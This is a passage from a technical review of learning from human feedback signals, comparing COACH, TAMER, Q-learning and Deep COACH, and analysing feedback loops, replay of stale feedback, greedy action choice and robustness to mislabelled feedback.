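Policy feedback, by contrast, immediately indicates whether a move was right, so a learner can succeed using only the current signal. After feedback on one correct move, that move has the highest total in its cell, and TAMER will choose it 85 per cent of the time, assuming four possible moves. The same signal raises COACH's probability of choosing the move from 25 to only about 26 per cent. This faster learning probably explains TAMER's slight lead.

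Q-learning instead maximizes the discounted sum of the feedback. With γ = 0.99, walking the best route earns eight +1s and a final +5, for a discounted total of about 12.3. Stepping forward and back forever earns +1 on every other move, which adds up to about 50. Even next to the goal, where finishing earns +5 immediately, stepping away and back forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²). This exceeds 5 whenever γ is above about 0.905, so at γ = 0.99 the optimal policy never finishes.

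Human trainers create these loops too. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had people train agents in a 30-cell maze, and each agent built a model of its trainer's feedback. Of the 42 models, 35 contained at least one loop with positive total feedback. Even among trainers who mostly punished, half created such a loop.

### Advantage feedback and a greedy learner

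One might expect advantage feedback to be hopeless for Q-learning, because the same move earns different feedback as the agent improves. But the advantage has a useful structure:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

This is the average temporal-difference error, which is the task reward plus a difference between two state values. Bahrpeyma reviews Ng and colleagues' 1999 theorem that adding such a difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to a reward doesn't change which policies are best if Φ is a fixed function of the state. Over a whole run, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the starting state's Φ remains, and that is the same for every policy.

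Advantage feedback is the case where Φ = V. Q-learning would therefore find the best policy for the task if the program always judged moves against the same fixed policy and used the same γ as the learner. But V changes as the agent learns, and Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee doesn't carry over when Φ depends on the learner's current policy.

The 2017 version of Q-learning had another problem, which MacGlashan and colleagues don't discuss but which follows from its settings. It always took the action with the highest value. Once one action in a state has the highest value, the agent's policy is to take it every time, so its advantage is exactly zero and the agent gets no feedback, whether the action is good or bad.

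Suppose Q-learning has stored the early advantages as its values for the robot at the junction, with 8 for driving straight, 3 for the detour and −2 for the door. The robot now always drives straight and gets zero feedback for it. Each time it docks, the stored value for driving straight shrinks by a fifth, and after five runs it is 2.6, below the 3 for the detour. The robot switches to the detour. Since the detour is now its policy, that gets zero feedback too, and its value shrinks to 2.4. The robot goes back to driving straight and alternates between the two routes from then on.

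On the grid, such an agent can also get stuck moving between two neighbouring cells. If both moves have the same leftover positive value and earn zero feedback, each visit shrinks that value by only 0.2 per cent when γ = 0.99, so the value takes about 350 visits to halve. This would fit what MacGlashan and colleagues saw, where agents floundered for a long time and some runs eventually started to converge.

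COACH avoids the problem because its softmax policy still occasionally selects the other actions, and the program's feedback measures exactly how much better or worse they are.

### Why TAMER struggled

The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes TAMER as treating feedback as an action's value under a fixed, ideal policy. Advantage feedback breaks that assumption, but TAMER could still work. Shah and colleagues argue that choosing the action with the highest advantage would be optimal if TAMER could keep up with the changing advantages. This is slightly too strong, because that action is only the best single change to the current policy. But repeating such changes is *policy iteration*, a standard method that does reach the best policy.

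So the difficulty is keeping up, and the two studies' versions of TAMER probably failed to do so for different reasons. In its pseudocode, the 2021 version always takes the action with the highest prediction and skips the update when feedback is zero. With exact advantages, it would stop learning in a state as soon as one action had the highest prediction, for the same reason as the greedy Q-learner. Shah and colleagues say that TAMER needs enough exploration, but they don't report how much their version explored.

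The 2017 version explored on a fifth of its steps, so it did get informative feedback. If it used the running total, its problem was that old signals never faded. Suppose an early signal of 1 added 0.2 to the wrong move, and the agent then settled into behaviour that takes about 500 steps to reach the goal. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth only about 0.03 from that distance, and getting one step closer adds about 0.0003, so it would take about 3,000 signals of that size to outweigh the early one. This rough calculation shows how a run could time out in every episode.

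Shah and colleagues mention that TAMER did well with advantage feedback in the 2017 study. This is true of its median, which became comparable to COACH's after about 10 episodes. But unlike an average, a median isn't affected by how badly the worst runs do as long as they are fewer than half, so it didn't reflect the 29 per cent that never improved. The studies' results for TAMER may therefore differ less than they seem to.

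### Why the studies disagree about Q-learning

Q-learning failed on policy feedback in 2017 but succeeded in 2021. The 2021 feedback lacked the +5 for reaching the goal, which should have made Q-learning do worse, because removing it lowers the threshold for looping from 0.905 to 0.62, the same as in the docking example.

Shah and colleagues don't report the discount factor, step size or exploration rate for their Q-learning agent, so the explanation has to be partly guesswork. One clue is that E-COACH succeeded too, although it is vulnerable to the same loop. Something common to both learners may have protected them. A low γ would do it. So would a task that continues after the agent reaches the goal, as Shah and colleagues' argument about policy feedback assumes. (E-COACH may also simply not have discovered the loop in 150 episodes.)

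The second possibility fits Knox and Stone's finding that loops do less harm in a continuing task. In the continuing version of their maze, 19 of the 23 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal all five times.

For advantage feedback, exploration is a more likely explanation. Suppose the robot at the junction usually drives straight but picks at random one time in ten. Driving straight then has an advantage of +0.5 and the detour −4.5, so trying the detour lowers the detour's stored value and the alternation stops. The 2021 agent may have explored this way, but the 2017 agent chose at random only to break ties.

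Chance could also account for some of the difference. If 14 per cent of Q-learning runs fail, ten runs will include no failures about 22 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues say only that Q-learning "appears to converge" with advantage feedback. They suggest that gradually lowering the step size might let the values and the policy settle together, but they leave this to future work.

### What a perfect trainer can and can't test

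A simulated trainer responds without delay and makes no mistakes, so when a learner fails, the cause must be its learning rule, its settings or the kind of feedback. Later experiments add mistakes by flipping labels.

COACH's win on advantage feedback was close to guaranteed. The simulated trainer had access to the task and the agent's policy, and used them to calculate the advantage, which is the quantity used in the policy gradient. In effect, COACH had a perfect critic. The design was even-handed, since the study also gave Q-learning and TAMER the kind of feedback each was designed for. But a learner's success with feedback designed for it is weak evidence that it will do well with people.

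The mismatched pairings are more informative, since the people in the dog experiment didn't give exact advantages either. In these pairings, COACH learned well from policy feedback and, with a longer trace, from reward feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that it learns robustly under several feedback strategies. But they had to change λ to get that result, and a programmer who doesn't know what kind of feedback to expect can't choose λ to suit it.

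It isn't clear that one setting would have worked for all three kinds of feedback. Since λ acts as a discount factor, COACH with a trace can fall into the policy-feedback loop too. With λ = 0.9, looping next to the goal is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7, slightly less than the 5 for finishing. With λ = 0.95, the value the TurtleBot used for ordinary presses, looping is worth about 9.7.

Unlike people, a program also can't change its teaching when the agent misbehaves. In the version of Knox and Stone's maze where reaching the goal ended the episode, all the trainers of agents with γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, but most trainers of agents with γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. One trainer of an agent with γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

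## Deep COACH: learning from pixels in Minecraft

The TurtleBot learned in two minutes partly because researchers had already reduced its camera image to 42 numbers about a pink ball and an orange cylinder. Each new kind of object would need new hand-built features. Arumugam and colleagues designed Deep COACH so that an agent could learn directly from raw pixels. Their agent moves around a room in the video game Minecraft. At each step it receives a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers, and a neural network turns the image into probabilities for three actions: go forward, rotate left or rotate right. The trainer can press "good" (+1) or "bad" (−1), and pressing neither counts as zero.

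Neural networks usually need far more examples than a person has the patience to give. Deep COACH therefore learns to process images before the trainer starts giving feedback, and then uses each piece of feedback many times.

### Learning to process images without a trainer

Before training, the agent moves at random and collects 10,000 images. The researchers use these to train an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses each image to 100 numbers, and the decoder redraws the image from them. This training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels.

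The researchers then discard the decoder, freeze the encoder and add two small layers that turn the 100 numbers into action probabilities. These layers have at most 30 hidden units. If the 100 numbers feed 30 units and those feed the three actions, the agent has to learn only about 3,100 parameters from the trainer's feedback. Freezing the encoder also prevents feedback on one task from damaging it, so it can be reused for other tasks in the same world.

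An encoder trained this way keeps whatever helps to redraw the picture, which may not be what matters for the task. A distant object covers few pixels, so the encoder could lose it with little increase in reconstruction error. This matters less in a plain room with one gold block in the middle. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that where people can demonstrate the task, learning from demonstrations could replace this stage.

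### One update, step by step

Real-time COACH uses each press once, with a trace that runs through the whole session. Deep COACH instead stores a *window* of experience each time the trainer presses a button. The window contains up to ten recent steps and ends with the action the algorithm assumes the trainer was judging, one step before the press. For each step, the window records the image, the action and the probability the policy gave that action at the time. The algorithm then starts an empty window, so a window never includes steps from before the previous press.

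At every step, the algorithm draws 16 stored windows at random. It goes through each window from the oldest step to the newest and builds a trace:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \rho\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}$$

The factor ρ is an *importance ratio*. Old windows contain too many of the actions that the old policy preferred, and the ratio is meant to correct for this. If the current policy is half as likely to take an action as the old policy was, the action counts for half as much.

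Suppose the trainer pressed "bad" at step 100, and the algorithm replays that window some time later. With λ = 0.35, the last four actions count as follows (the probabilities are invented):

| Step | Action | Trace weight | Probability then | Probability now | Ratio | Weight × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Rotate left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 98 | Rotate left | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
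| 97 | Forward | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| 96 | Forward | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.05 |

The algorithm multiplies the finished trace by the feedback, −1. For the image at step 99, this lowers the preference for rotating left by 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42 and raises the other two preferences by 0.42 in total. The change for step 96 is much smaller, because the trace weight has fallen to about 4 per cent. Before the ratios are applied, the last two actions have about 88 per cent of the weight in a full window, so the limit of ten steps has little effect.

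A step lasts just over a second, according to the paper's main text, so a press mostly judges the last two or three seconds of behaviour before the assumed delay. (A footnote gives four actions per second, but 500 steps in 10 to 15 minutes works out at 1.2 to 1.8 seconds each.)

The algorithm averages the 16 results and adds one more term:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left[ \frac{1}{16} \sum_{w} F_w\, e_w + \beta\, \nabla_\theta H\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr) \right]$$

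F is the feedback stored with each window, and H is the policy's *entropy*, −Σ π log π, which is largest when all the actions are equally likely. The extra term pushes the policy towards equal probabilities in the agent's current state, with a strength of β = 1.5.

Arumugam and colleagues use this *entropy regularisation* to make the agent responsive. If the most probable action is only slightly ahead, a few presses can make another action the most probable, and the trainer soon sees a change. They argue that a trainer who sees no change will get frustrated and give up. The term also keeps a few mistaken presses from locking in the policy early on.

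An entropy coefficient of 1.5 is high. If one action in a single state earns +1 and the other two earn −1, the policy that maximises average feedback plus 1.5 times entropy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{f/1.5}$, or about 65, 17 and 17 per cent. Real updates mix many states, so this is only a rough guide, but an agent that sampled its actions from such a policy would make a wrong move about one time in three. Deep COACH avoids this by always taking the most probable action.

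### Two tasks in one room

Arumugam and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks in a 10 × 10 room. In goal navigation, the agent had to find a gold block in the centre, and in perimeter patrol, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. A simple reward for patrolling is hard to write because an agent that earned points at each corner and lost them for crossing the middle could just stay at one corner. A trainer, however, can say "bad" when the agent stops.

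They compared Deep COACH with the original COACH, which used a linear policy on the same 100 image features, and with Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues' neural-network version of TAMER, which also replays stored feedback.

| | Goal navigation | Perimeter patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs per learner | 5 | 3 |
| Measure | Reward hidden from the agent: +200 for the block, −1 per step, at most 200 steps | Distance from the centre and angle around it, over 500 steps |
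| Deep COACH | Reached the block consistently after a few episodes | Patrolled regularly, with brief lapses |
| Deep TAMER | Also reached it consistently, but needed many early presses before its behaviour changed | Went round slowly, with frequent stops |
| Linear COACH | Sometimes reached it, but failed to generalise | No regular pattern |

Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 presses. It outperformed Deep TAMER most clearly in the patrol task. Deep TAMER spread each press over actions from 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier, so presses in quick succession gave credit to overlapping sets of actions. Arumugam and colleagues found that this made the agent loop between rotating left and right.

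Linear COACH sometimes got "locked" into repeating one action, and feedback could not change it. Arumugam and colleagues suspect this happens because the model maps a large input directly to a few outputs. The exact policy gradient may also contribute, since criticism barely lowers the probability of an action that the agent is almost certain to take. The TurtleBot's update rule avoided this problem, and Deep COACH reduces it by keeping the action probabilities closer together.

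We can't tell which part of Deep COACH made the difference, because the experiments didn't remove its additions one at a time. It has a larger network, replay and entropy regularisation, which the linear version lacked. The researchers chose the settings by "prolonged but informal tuning". Linear COACH used the same learning rate and λ as Deep COACH, and Deep TAMER used the same learning rate. These values may not have been the best for those two learners.

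The only trainers were two of the paper's authors, who did a warm-up run before each recorded one. Arumugam and colleagues leave tests with novice trainers to future work and don't claim that most users would succeed. Poole and Lee add that the tests cover few environments and include no standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

In both tasks, the trainers pressed less often as the agent improved. In the patrol task, they briefly pressed more to correct some forgetting, but had almost stopped by the end. In goal navigation, most presses were early criticism, with relatively little praise. Arumugam and colleagues take the decline as a sign that feedback depends on the policy. The decline fits that view, but a trainer who simply corrects mistakes will also press less as the agent makes fewer of them.

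The forgetting appeared late in the patrol task, when the Deep COACH agent sometimes cut across the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to small sets of updates from the replay buffer. The agent almost always recovered after a few more updates, but some Deep TAMER agents never did.

### Old praise in the replay buffer

Unlike the original COACH, Deep COACH keeps changing the policy while the trainer is silent, because it replays old feedback at every step. The replay buffer has no size limit, so it never discards feedback.

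Early presses have the most influence because the algorithm replays them most often. Suppose 100 presses arrive evenly over 500 steps. By the end, the algorithm will have replayed the press from step 50 about 180 times, the one from step 250 about 56 times and the one from step 450 about 8 times. The real trainers gave most of their feedback early, so an even larger share of the feedback replayed from the buffer comes from when the agent was still clumsy.

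Replaying old feedback conflicts with the reason for using COACH, because an advantage goes out of date as the policy changes. If the trainer praised the robot's detour at the junction early in training, the importance ratio adjusts how much that stored detour counts later, but the feedback attached to it is still "good". Replay doesn't conflict with TAMER's assumptions, because TAMER treats feedback on an action as fixed, so old feedback can count as much as new.

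Deep COACH takes its ratios from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012). The method in that paper is *off-policy*, meaning that it improves one policy using actions that another policy chose. Its critic keeps re-estimating values for the policy it is improving. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives the same kind of update, which also uses the current policy's action value. Such a critic can re-evaluate an old action. If it has stored the detour's average reward of −4 and that the detour led to the side room, it can compute −4 + 9 − 2 = 3 early in training and −4 + 9 − 8.5 = −3.5 later. With COACH, the agent doesn't have to learn a critic, but this means that nothing updates old feedback when the algorithm replays it.

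Stale feedback does less harm than one might expect if it is exact and covers every action. In the example with three actions worth 0, 4 and 10, the skilled agent might replay feedback that the trainer gave to the clumsy one. The table shows the average change in each preference, in multiples of the step size, assuming that the clumsy agent chose its actions at random and the ratios are correct.

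| Action | Early advantage | Current advantage | Change from replayed early feedback | Change from current feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | −1.1 | −8.6 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Middling | +2.9 | −4.6 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Best | +8.9 | +1.4 | +1.12 | +1.12 |

The two sets of changes are identical. The state value rose from 1.1 to 8.6, so every advantage fell by 7.5, and an equal shift for every action is only a baseline. The old praise for the middling action does no harm because the old praise for the best action is much larger.

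Deep COACH can't rely on this, because it doesn't record how large an advantage is. If the trainer reports only the signs, the early feedback on the three actions is −1, +1 and +1. Replaying it changes the middling action's preference by +0.015 on average, whereas current feedback would change it by −0.24. The old praise has almost the same effect as rating the middling action as highly as the best one.

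The cancellation also requires action values to stay the same, but they often change. Suppose a patrolling agent used to get stuck at walls, so the trainer pressed "bad" whenever it walked up to one. Once the agent learns to turn at walls, walking up to them is the right thing to do. The value of going forward has risen relative to the alternatives, so no baseline can correct the old criticism.

Stale signals like these could have caused some of the lapses in the patrol task, but so could an unlucky draw of windows, and the experiments don't separate the two. New criticism eventually enters the buffer and competes with the old praise, but deleting old windows would be a more direct remedy. The agent would then have fewer examples to learn from, however, and might forget behaviour that the trainer has stopped praising.

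### Always taking the most probable action

Arumugam and colleagues describe choosing actions greedily as consistent with COACH, but the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues published draws each action at random from the policy.

Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind the importance ratios also requires random actions, but they argue that the update still captures "the spirit" of how the policy should change. Their practical defence is that trainers can't judge erratic behaviour. This is a good reason given the strong entropy term, although that term causes much of the problem. Few people could tell what an agent was trying to do if a third of its moves were mistakes.

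Choosing actions greedily makes the ratios wrong. In the worked example, the network gave rotating left a probability of 0.5 at step 99, and the algorithm stored that number. But rotating left was the most probable action, so the agent was certain to choose it, and the ratio should be 0.3/1 = 0.3, not 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With three actions, the most probable one has a probability of at least a third, so the ratio can be up to three times too large.

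That lower limit prevents any ratio from exceeding 3, so Deep COACH doesn't need a separate cap in the code. In other methods, dividing by a tiny probability can produce an enormous update, and *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016) caps the ratios to keep learning stable.

The actions the agent doesn't take are a bigger problem. Degris and colleagues assume that the policy choosing the actions gives every action at least some minimum probability in every state. A greedy agent gives all but one action a probability of zero, so the trainer never gets to give feedback on the others, and no ratio can make up for that. The cancellation in the last table also fails, because the old praise for the middling action is harmless only if the buffer also contains the larger praise for the best one.

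Greedy choice also gives every action the agent takes an advantage of zero, however bad the action is, as it did for the greedy Q-learner on the grid. A trainer who gave exact advantages for the behaviour on the screen would therefore never press a button, and Deep COACH would learn nothing. The network's action probabilities define a different policy, under which advantages can be nonzero, but the trainer can't see those probabilities.

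The two trainers did press buttons, so they must have been comparing the agent with something other than its current greedy policy. They were probably comparing it with the behaviour they wanted, which would explain why so much of the early feedback was negative. It would also explain how a greedy agent can learn, since each "bad" shrinks the current action's lead until another action overtakes it and the agent tries that one. If the trainers had stayed silent about a mediocre habit, as the exact advantage requires, the agent would have been stuck with it, so in this respect Deep COACH works because its trainers don't give feedback the way COACH assumes.

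As a compromise, the agent could take its most probable action nine times in ten and otherwise pick any action at random. With three actions, it would take a less probable one about once in 15 steps, which a trainer could probably tolerate. Every action would have a known probability of at least 3 per cent, so the algorithm could compute correct ratios.

### Which guarantees carry over

The convergence argument for the original COACH assumes that feedback fits the current policy and that actions are drawn from that policy. Deep COACH violates the first assumption by replaying old feedback and the second by choosing actions greedily. The E-COACH proofs by Shah and colleagues don't apply either, because they also average over actions drawn from the current policy, and E-COACH uses each feedback signal only when it arrives.

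Deep COACH doesn't meet the conditions of the off-policy theory, which would otherwise be the natural replacement. Degris and colleagues prove convergence when a fixed policy chooses the actions, a critic tracks the policy being improved, and λ = 0. In Deep COACH, the policy that chooses the actions changes, there is no critic, and λ = 0.35.

Their theory also has a gap. When a policy changes, the value of each action changes too, because the agent will behave differently afterwards. The off-policy update omits this effect because it is hard to estimate. Degris and colleagues originally argued that the update still improves the policy, but an erratum restricts this result to policies with separate parameters for each state, which excludes neural networks because they share parameters across states.

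*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) proves with a three-state example that the omission can lead to a bad result. Two of the states look the same to the policy, and the shortcut settles on a suboptimal compromise between them. Something similar could happen in Deep COACH if the frozen encoder gave nearly the same 100 numbers to two views that call for different actions. The paper also shows that the shortcut finds the same solution as the full gradient if the policy is flexible enough, which helps explain why methods that use the shortcut often work well.

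Even with these problems fixed, the entropy term would make Deep COACH converge to a compromise between getting good feedback and giving all actions equal probability. This needn't matter much. In the single-state example, the best action has a probability of only 65 per cent, but it is still the most probable, so a greedy agent would always take it.

None of the convergence guarantees therefore applies to Deep COACH as Arumugam and colleagues ran it. The calculation for the three actions shows only that replayed feedback would push the policy in the right direction on average if the agent drew its actions at random, the trainer reported exact advantages and the action values hadn't changed. That result covers a single update in a single state, and it doesn't imply that training converges. The evidence that Deep COACH works comes from experiments, in eight recorded runs with two expert trainers.

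## Binary, mistaken and scarce feedback

The two experts who trained Deep COACH had two buttons, "good" and "bad", and needed fewer than 100 presses per task. Other people would probably make more mistakes with the same buttons and might lose patience sooner. Extra feedback can make up for random mistakes, but it can't show how much better or worse an action was, because the buttons record only "good" or "bad".

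### When every press counts the same

Suppose a robot comes equally often to three junctions that look identical to its camera, so it must turn left with the same probability, q, at all three. Turning left is worth 10 points more than turning right at junction A, and 1 point less at B and C. The table shows the advantages for q = 0.5 and what a trainer who never makes a mistake would press.

| Junction | Advantage of left | Advantage of right | Press after left | Press after right |
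|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −5 | good | bad |
| B | −0.5 | +0.5 | bad | good |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | bad | good |

Averaged over the junctions and the robot's choices, the COACH update changes the preference for turning left in proportion to

$$\text{exact advantages: } q(1-q)\,\frac{10-1-1}{3}, \qquad \text{signs only: } 2q(1-q)\,\frac{1-1-1}{3}$$

For every q between 0 and 1, the first expression is positive and the second is negative. The robot learns to turn left every time, which is the best it can do, if it receives exact advantages, but if it receives only their signs, it learns to turn right every time and loses an average of 2.7 points per junction. More feedback would only make it more likely to turn right.

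With binary feedback, the algorithm still converges, but to the policy that earns the most approval. Turning right is correct at two junctions out of three, but the trainer can't use the buttons to indicate that the third matters more. The convergence argument for COACH therefore doesn't cover binary feedback, even from a perfect trainer.

The problem arises because the junctions share a parameter. If the robot could tell them apart, the best action at each would always earn "good", the highest signal available, so the average update would never make that action less likely. Deep COACH falls between these two cases because its encoder can make different situations look similar to the policy.

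A trainer could avoid the problem by ignoring the small mistakes at B and C. That would leave only the presses at A, and the robot would learn to turn left. Pressing three times at each visit to A would also work. Giving a number instead of a press is harder for the trainer. *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people taught a robot a cup-and-ball game. The participants found it easier to compare two movements than to score them, because each score had to be consistent with the ones before.

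### What wrong labels cost

Now suppose the trainer hits the wrong button with probability p, whatever the robot is doing. A signal f arrives as −f when that happens, so its average is

$$(1-p)f + p(-f) = (1-2p)f$$

As long as p is below 50 per cent, the average update points the same way as before but is smaller. At 40 per cent it is a fifth of its original size. Every press is still +1 or −1, so individual updates don't shrink and the noise stays as large as before. Averaging n updates reduces noise in proportion to 1/√n, so making the noise five times smaller to match the weaker signal takes 25 times as many presses.

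| Wrong presses | Average signal | Presses needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

(These factors are minimums. They are close to exact when the updates are already noisy because the agent visits different states and tries different actions.)

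Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, get the same factor for a method that trains language models on people's comparisons of two answers. For a simple class of policies, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2p), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. With 40 per cent errors (p = 0.4), getting the same bound as with no errors also takes 25 times as much data.

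The two kinds of mistake don't have to be equally common. A lenient trainer might approve every right move and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Right moves then average +1 and wrong moves −0.2, so the gap is 1.2 instead of 2. The overall shift towards praise is only a baseline, and the agent still learns.

Mistakes that always fall on the same action are much worse than random ones. In mountain car, a novice might press "bad" every time the car backs away from the goal to gather speed. This trainer could judge 80 per cent of moves correctly, but more feedback would only reinforce the mistake. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a wrong label as depending on what the person is judging, which is more realistic than a single error rate.

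Random mistakes also have to be new each time to cancel out. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models to write code and randomly reversed the test results that served as rewards. With error rates of up to 20 per cent, the main model scored within 1 percentage point of error-free training, although at 20 per cent the uncertainty allows for a loss of about 3 points. At 40 per cent, performance dropped substantially. The models could tolerate this many errors partly because the researchers drew new errors each time training returned to a problem.

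Deep COACH instead stores each label and replays it many times, mistakes included. If an agent has five labels for an action and each is wrong with probability 0.4, there is about a 32 per cent chance that most of them are wrong. Replaying the five labels a thousand times doesn't change that chance. With 101 separate labels, it drops to about 2 per cent.

### Deep COACH with flipped labels

*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) tested Deep COACH with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of its labels flipped. It used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), finding a key to unlock a door and reach a goal (Door Key), and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Instead of a person, a scripted teacher compared the agent's action with a previously trained expert policy's choice at fixed intervals, and gave +1 if they matched and −1 if they didn't.

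With unlimited labels, the agent learned Cart Pole even when 40 per cent of them were wrong, though slowly. With a budget of 1,000 labels, performance got much worse as errors increased, and the agent eventually lost what it had learned. The same happened in Lunar Lander with a budget of 5,000. In Door Key, with 40 per cent of labels wrong, the agent's score reached about 0.4 with unlimited labels and 0.2 with a limited number, where a perfect score is just under 1.

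This roughly matches the calculation. In Cart Pole, 1,000 clean labels were enough for a nearly perfect score, but 750 were not. When 40 per cent of labels are wrong, 1,000 labels are worth at most about 40 clean ones. Matching 1,000 clean labels would take 25,000 labels with that error rate, or about 14 hours of work for a person pressing a button every two seconds.

### Filtering and relabelling

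CANDERE-COACH tries to get more out of a small budget by finding the wrong labels. It adds a classifier, a second network that takes a state and an action and predicts the probability that the correct label is "good". Li and colleagues first train the classifier on a small set of error-free labels. The algorithm then processes each batch of stored labels, 256 at a time in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, in four steps:

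1. Calculate each label's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to that label. If the classifier puts "good" at 90 per cent, a "good" has a loss of 0.11 and a "bad" a loss of 2.3.
2. Keep the labels with the smallest losses. The share to keep is the share of labels that the programmer knows to be correct. With 30 per cent errors, that is 179 of the 256.
3. Flip the most suspicious of the other labels and discard the rest. The relabelling rate is 0.6. If it applies to the 77 rejected labels, the algorithm flips 46 and discards 31.
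4. Train both the policy and the classifier on the kept and flipped labels.

The filter can help a lot even without relabelling. In Cart Pole with 30 per cent errors, it raised the share of correct labels from 70 to about 95 per cent. By the earlier calculation, a raw label is worth 0.4² = 0.16 of a clean one. Keeping 70 per cent of the labels at 95 per cent accuracy raises this to 0.7 × 0.9² ≈ 0.57 per label collected, about 3.5 times as much. This assumes that the remaining errors are random, which is optimistic because a classifier tends to make the same mistake in similar situations.

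Li and colleagues compared the full method with two versions of Deep COACH that had the same number of clean labels. One collected them from states it visited, and the other started with the classifier's clean dataset in its replay buffer. Each experiment had ten runs.

| Task | 30% errors | 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Learned well, while Deep COACH was very unstable | Learned, but unstably, while Deep COACH failed |
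| Door Key | Better than both versions of Deep COACH | Better than both |
| Lunar Lander | Better than both, which stayed below 200 points | Best of the three, but below 200 on average at the end |

According to the abstract, the agent can learn successfully with up to 40 per cent of the feedback wrong. It did not do so in Lunar Lander, the hardest task, where a score above 200 counts as success.

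Li and colleagues also tested a version without relabelling, and another with neither relabelling nor updates to the classifier, to find out which parts mattered. The next table gives the size of the clean dataset with which each version outperformed Deep COACH, according to their summary.

| Task and error rate | Fixed filter | Retrained filter | Retrained filter with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
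| Cart Pole, 30% | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Cart Pole, 40% | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Door Key, 30% | Failed with 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Door Key, 40% | Failed with 12 | Failed with 12 | 12 |
| Lunar Lander, 30% and 40% | Failed with 150 | Failed with 150 | 150 |

(For Door Key at 30 per cent, their text is less favourable to the retrained filter without relabelling, and puts it about level with Deep COACH.)

Retraining matters because the agent keeps reaching states that are missing from the clean dataset. In Cart Pole with 30 per cent errors and 25 clean examples, only about 70 per cent of the labels that passed the fixed filter were correct, no better than with no filter. Retraining raised this to 95 per cent. It helped less at 40 per cent errors, when the classifier was learning from more of its own mistakes.

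A bad filter can also be worse than no filter. When labels were unlimited and 40 per cent of them were wrong, plain Deep COACH eventually learned Cart Pole almost perfectly, but CANDERE-COACH, which filters its labels, performed very poorly when its clean dataset was too small.

### What the filter assumes

The programmer has to know the teacher's error rate, and a wrong guess can make the labels worse. Suppose the programmer sets it at 40 per cent but the teacher is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. A batch of 256 labels then contains about 26 mistakes. The algorithm rejects 102 labels and, if the relabelling rate works as described above, flips 61 of them. Even if the classifier ranked every label perfectly, about 35 of those flips would turn correct labels into mistakes. The policy would then train on labels with a 16 per cent error rate, higher than the teacher's own.

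The clean dataset is also more informative than a few correct presses. Li and colleagues built it by choosing states and marking the expert's action in each as "good" and all the others as "bad". A person would have to know the best action in each state to do this, so the dataset is closer to a set of demonstrations than to feedback on what the agent did. When the starting dataset contained errors too, the method still worked in Cart Pole at error rates of 10 and 20 per cent but began to degrade at 30 per cent.

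A more basic assumption is that every action in a given state has one correct label, which never changes. COACH was designed for feedback that does change, as when the trainer praises the robot's detour early on and criticizes it later. A classifier that has learned from the early presses would give the later "bad" a high loss, and the algorithm might flip it back to "good". If the trainer's standards rise as the agent improves, the filter could remove the feedback that reflects those higher standards.

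The scripted teacher never exposes this conflict, because its expert policy is fixed. It gives policy feedback, so the experiments show that Deep COACH can learn from noisy labels of that kind, but they don't test the advantage reading. Li and colleagues also added their filter to Deep TAMER, which assumes a fixed standard. With the filter, Deep TAMER learned well at 30 per cent errors and less well at 40 per cent, a pattern similar to that of the COACH version.

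### How often people get it wrong

Some people have error rates well below 40 per cent. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports rates of 5 to 10 per cent when people compared clips of video games. These errors did little harm in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Rating single actions as they happen is harder. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) had 20 students with no machine-learning experience help an agent learn mountain car. Ten students pressed "yes" or "no" after the agent's actions, and the other ten told it which way to accelerate next. The students had half a second per step by default. The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the ratings. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, the ratings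 were right at most slightly more than half the time.

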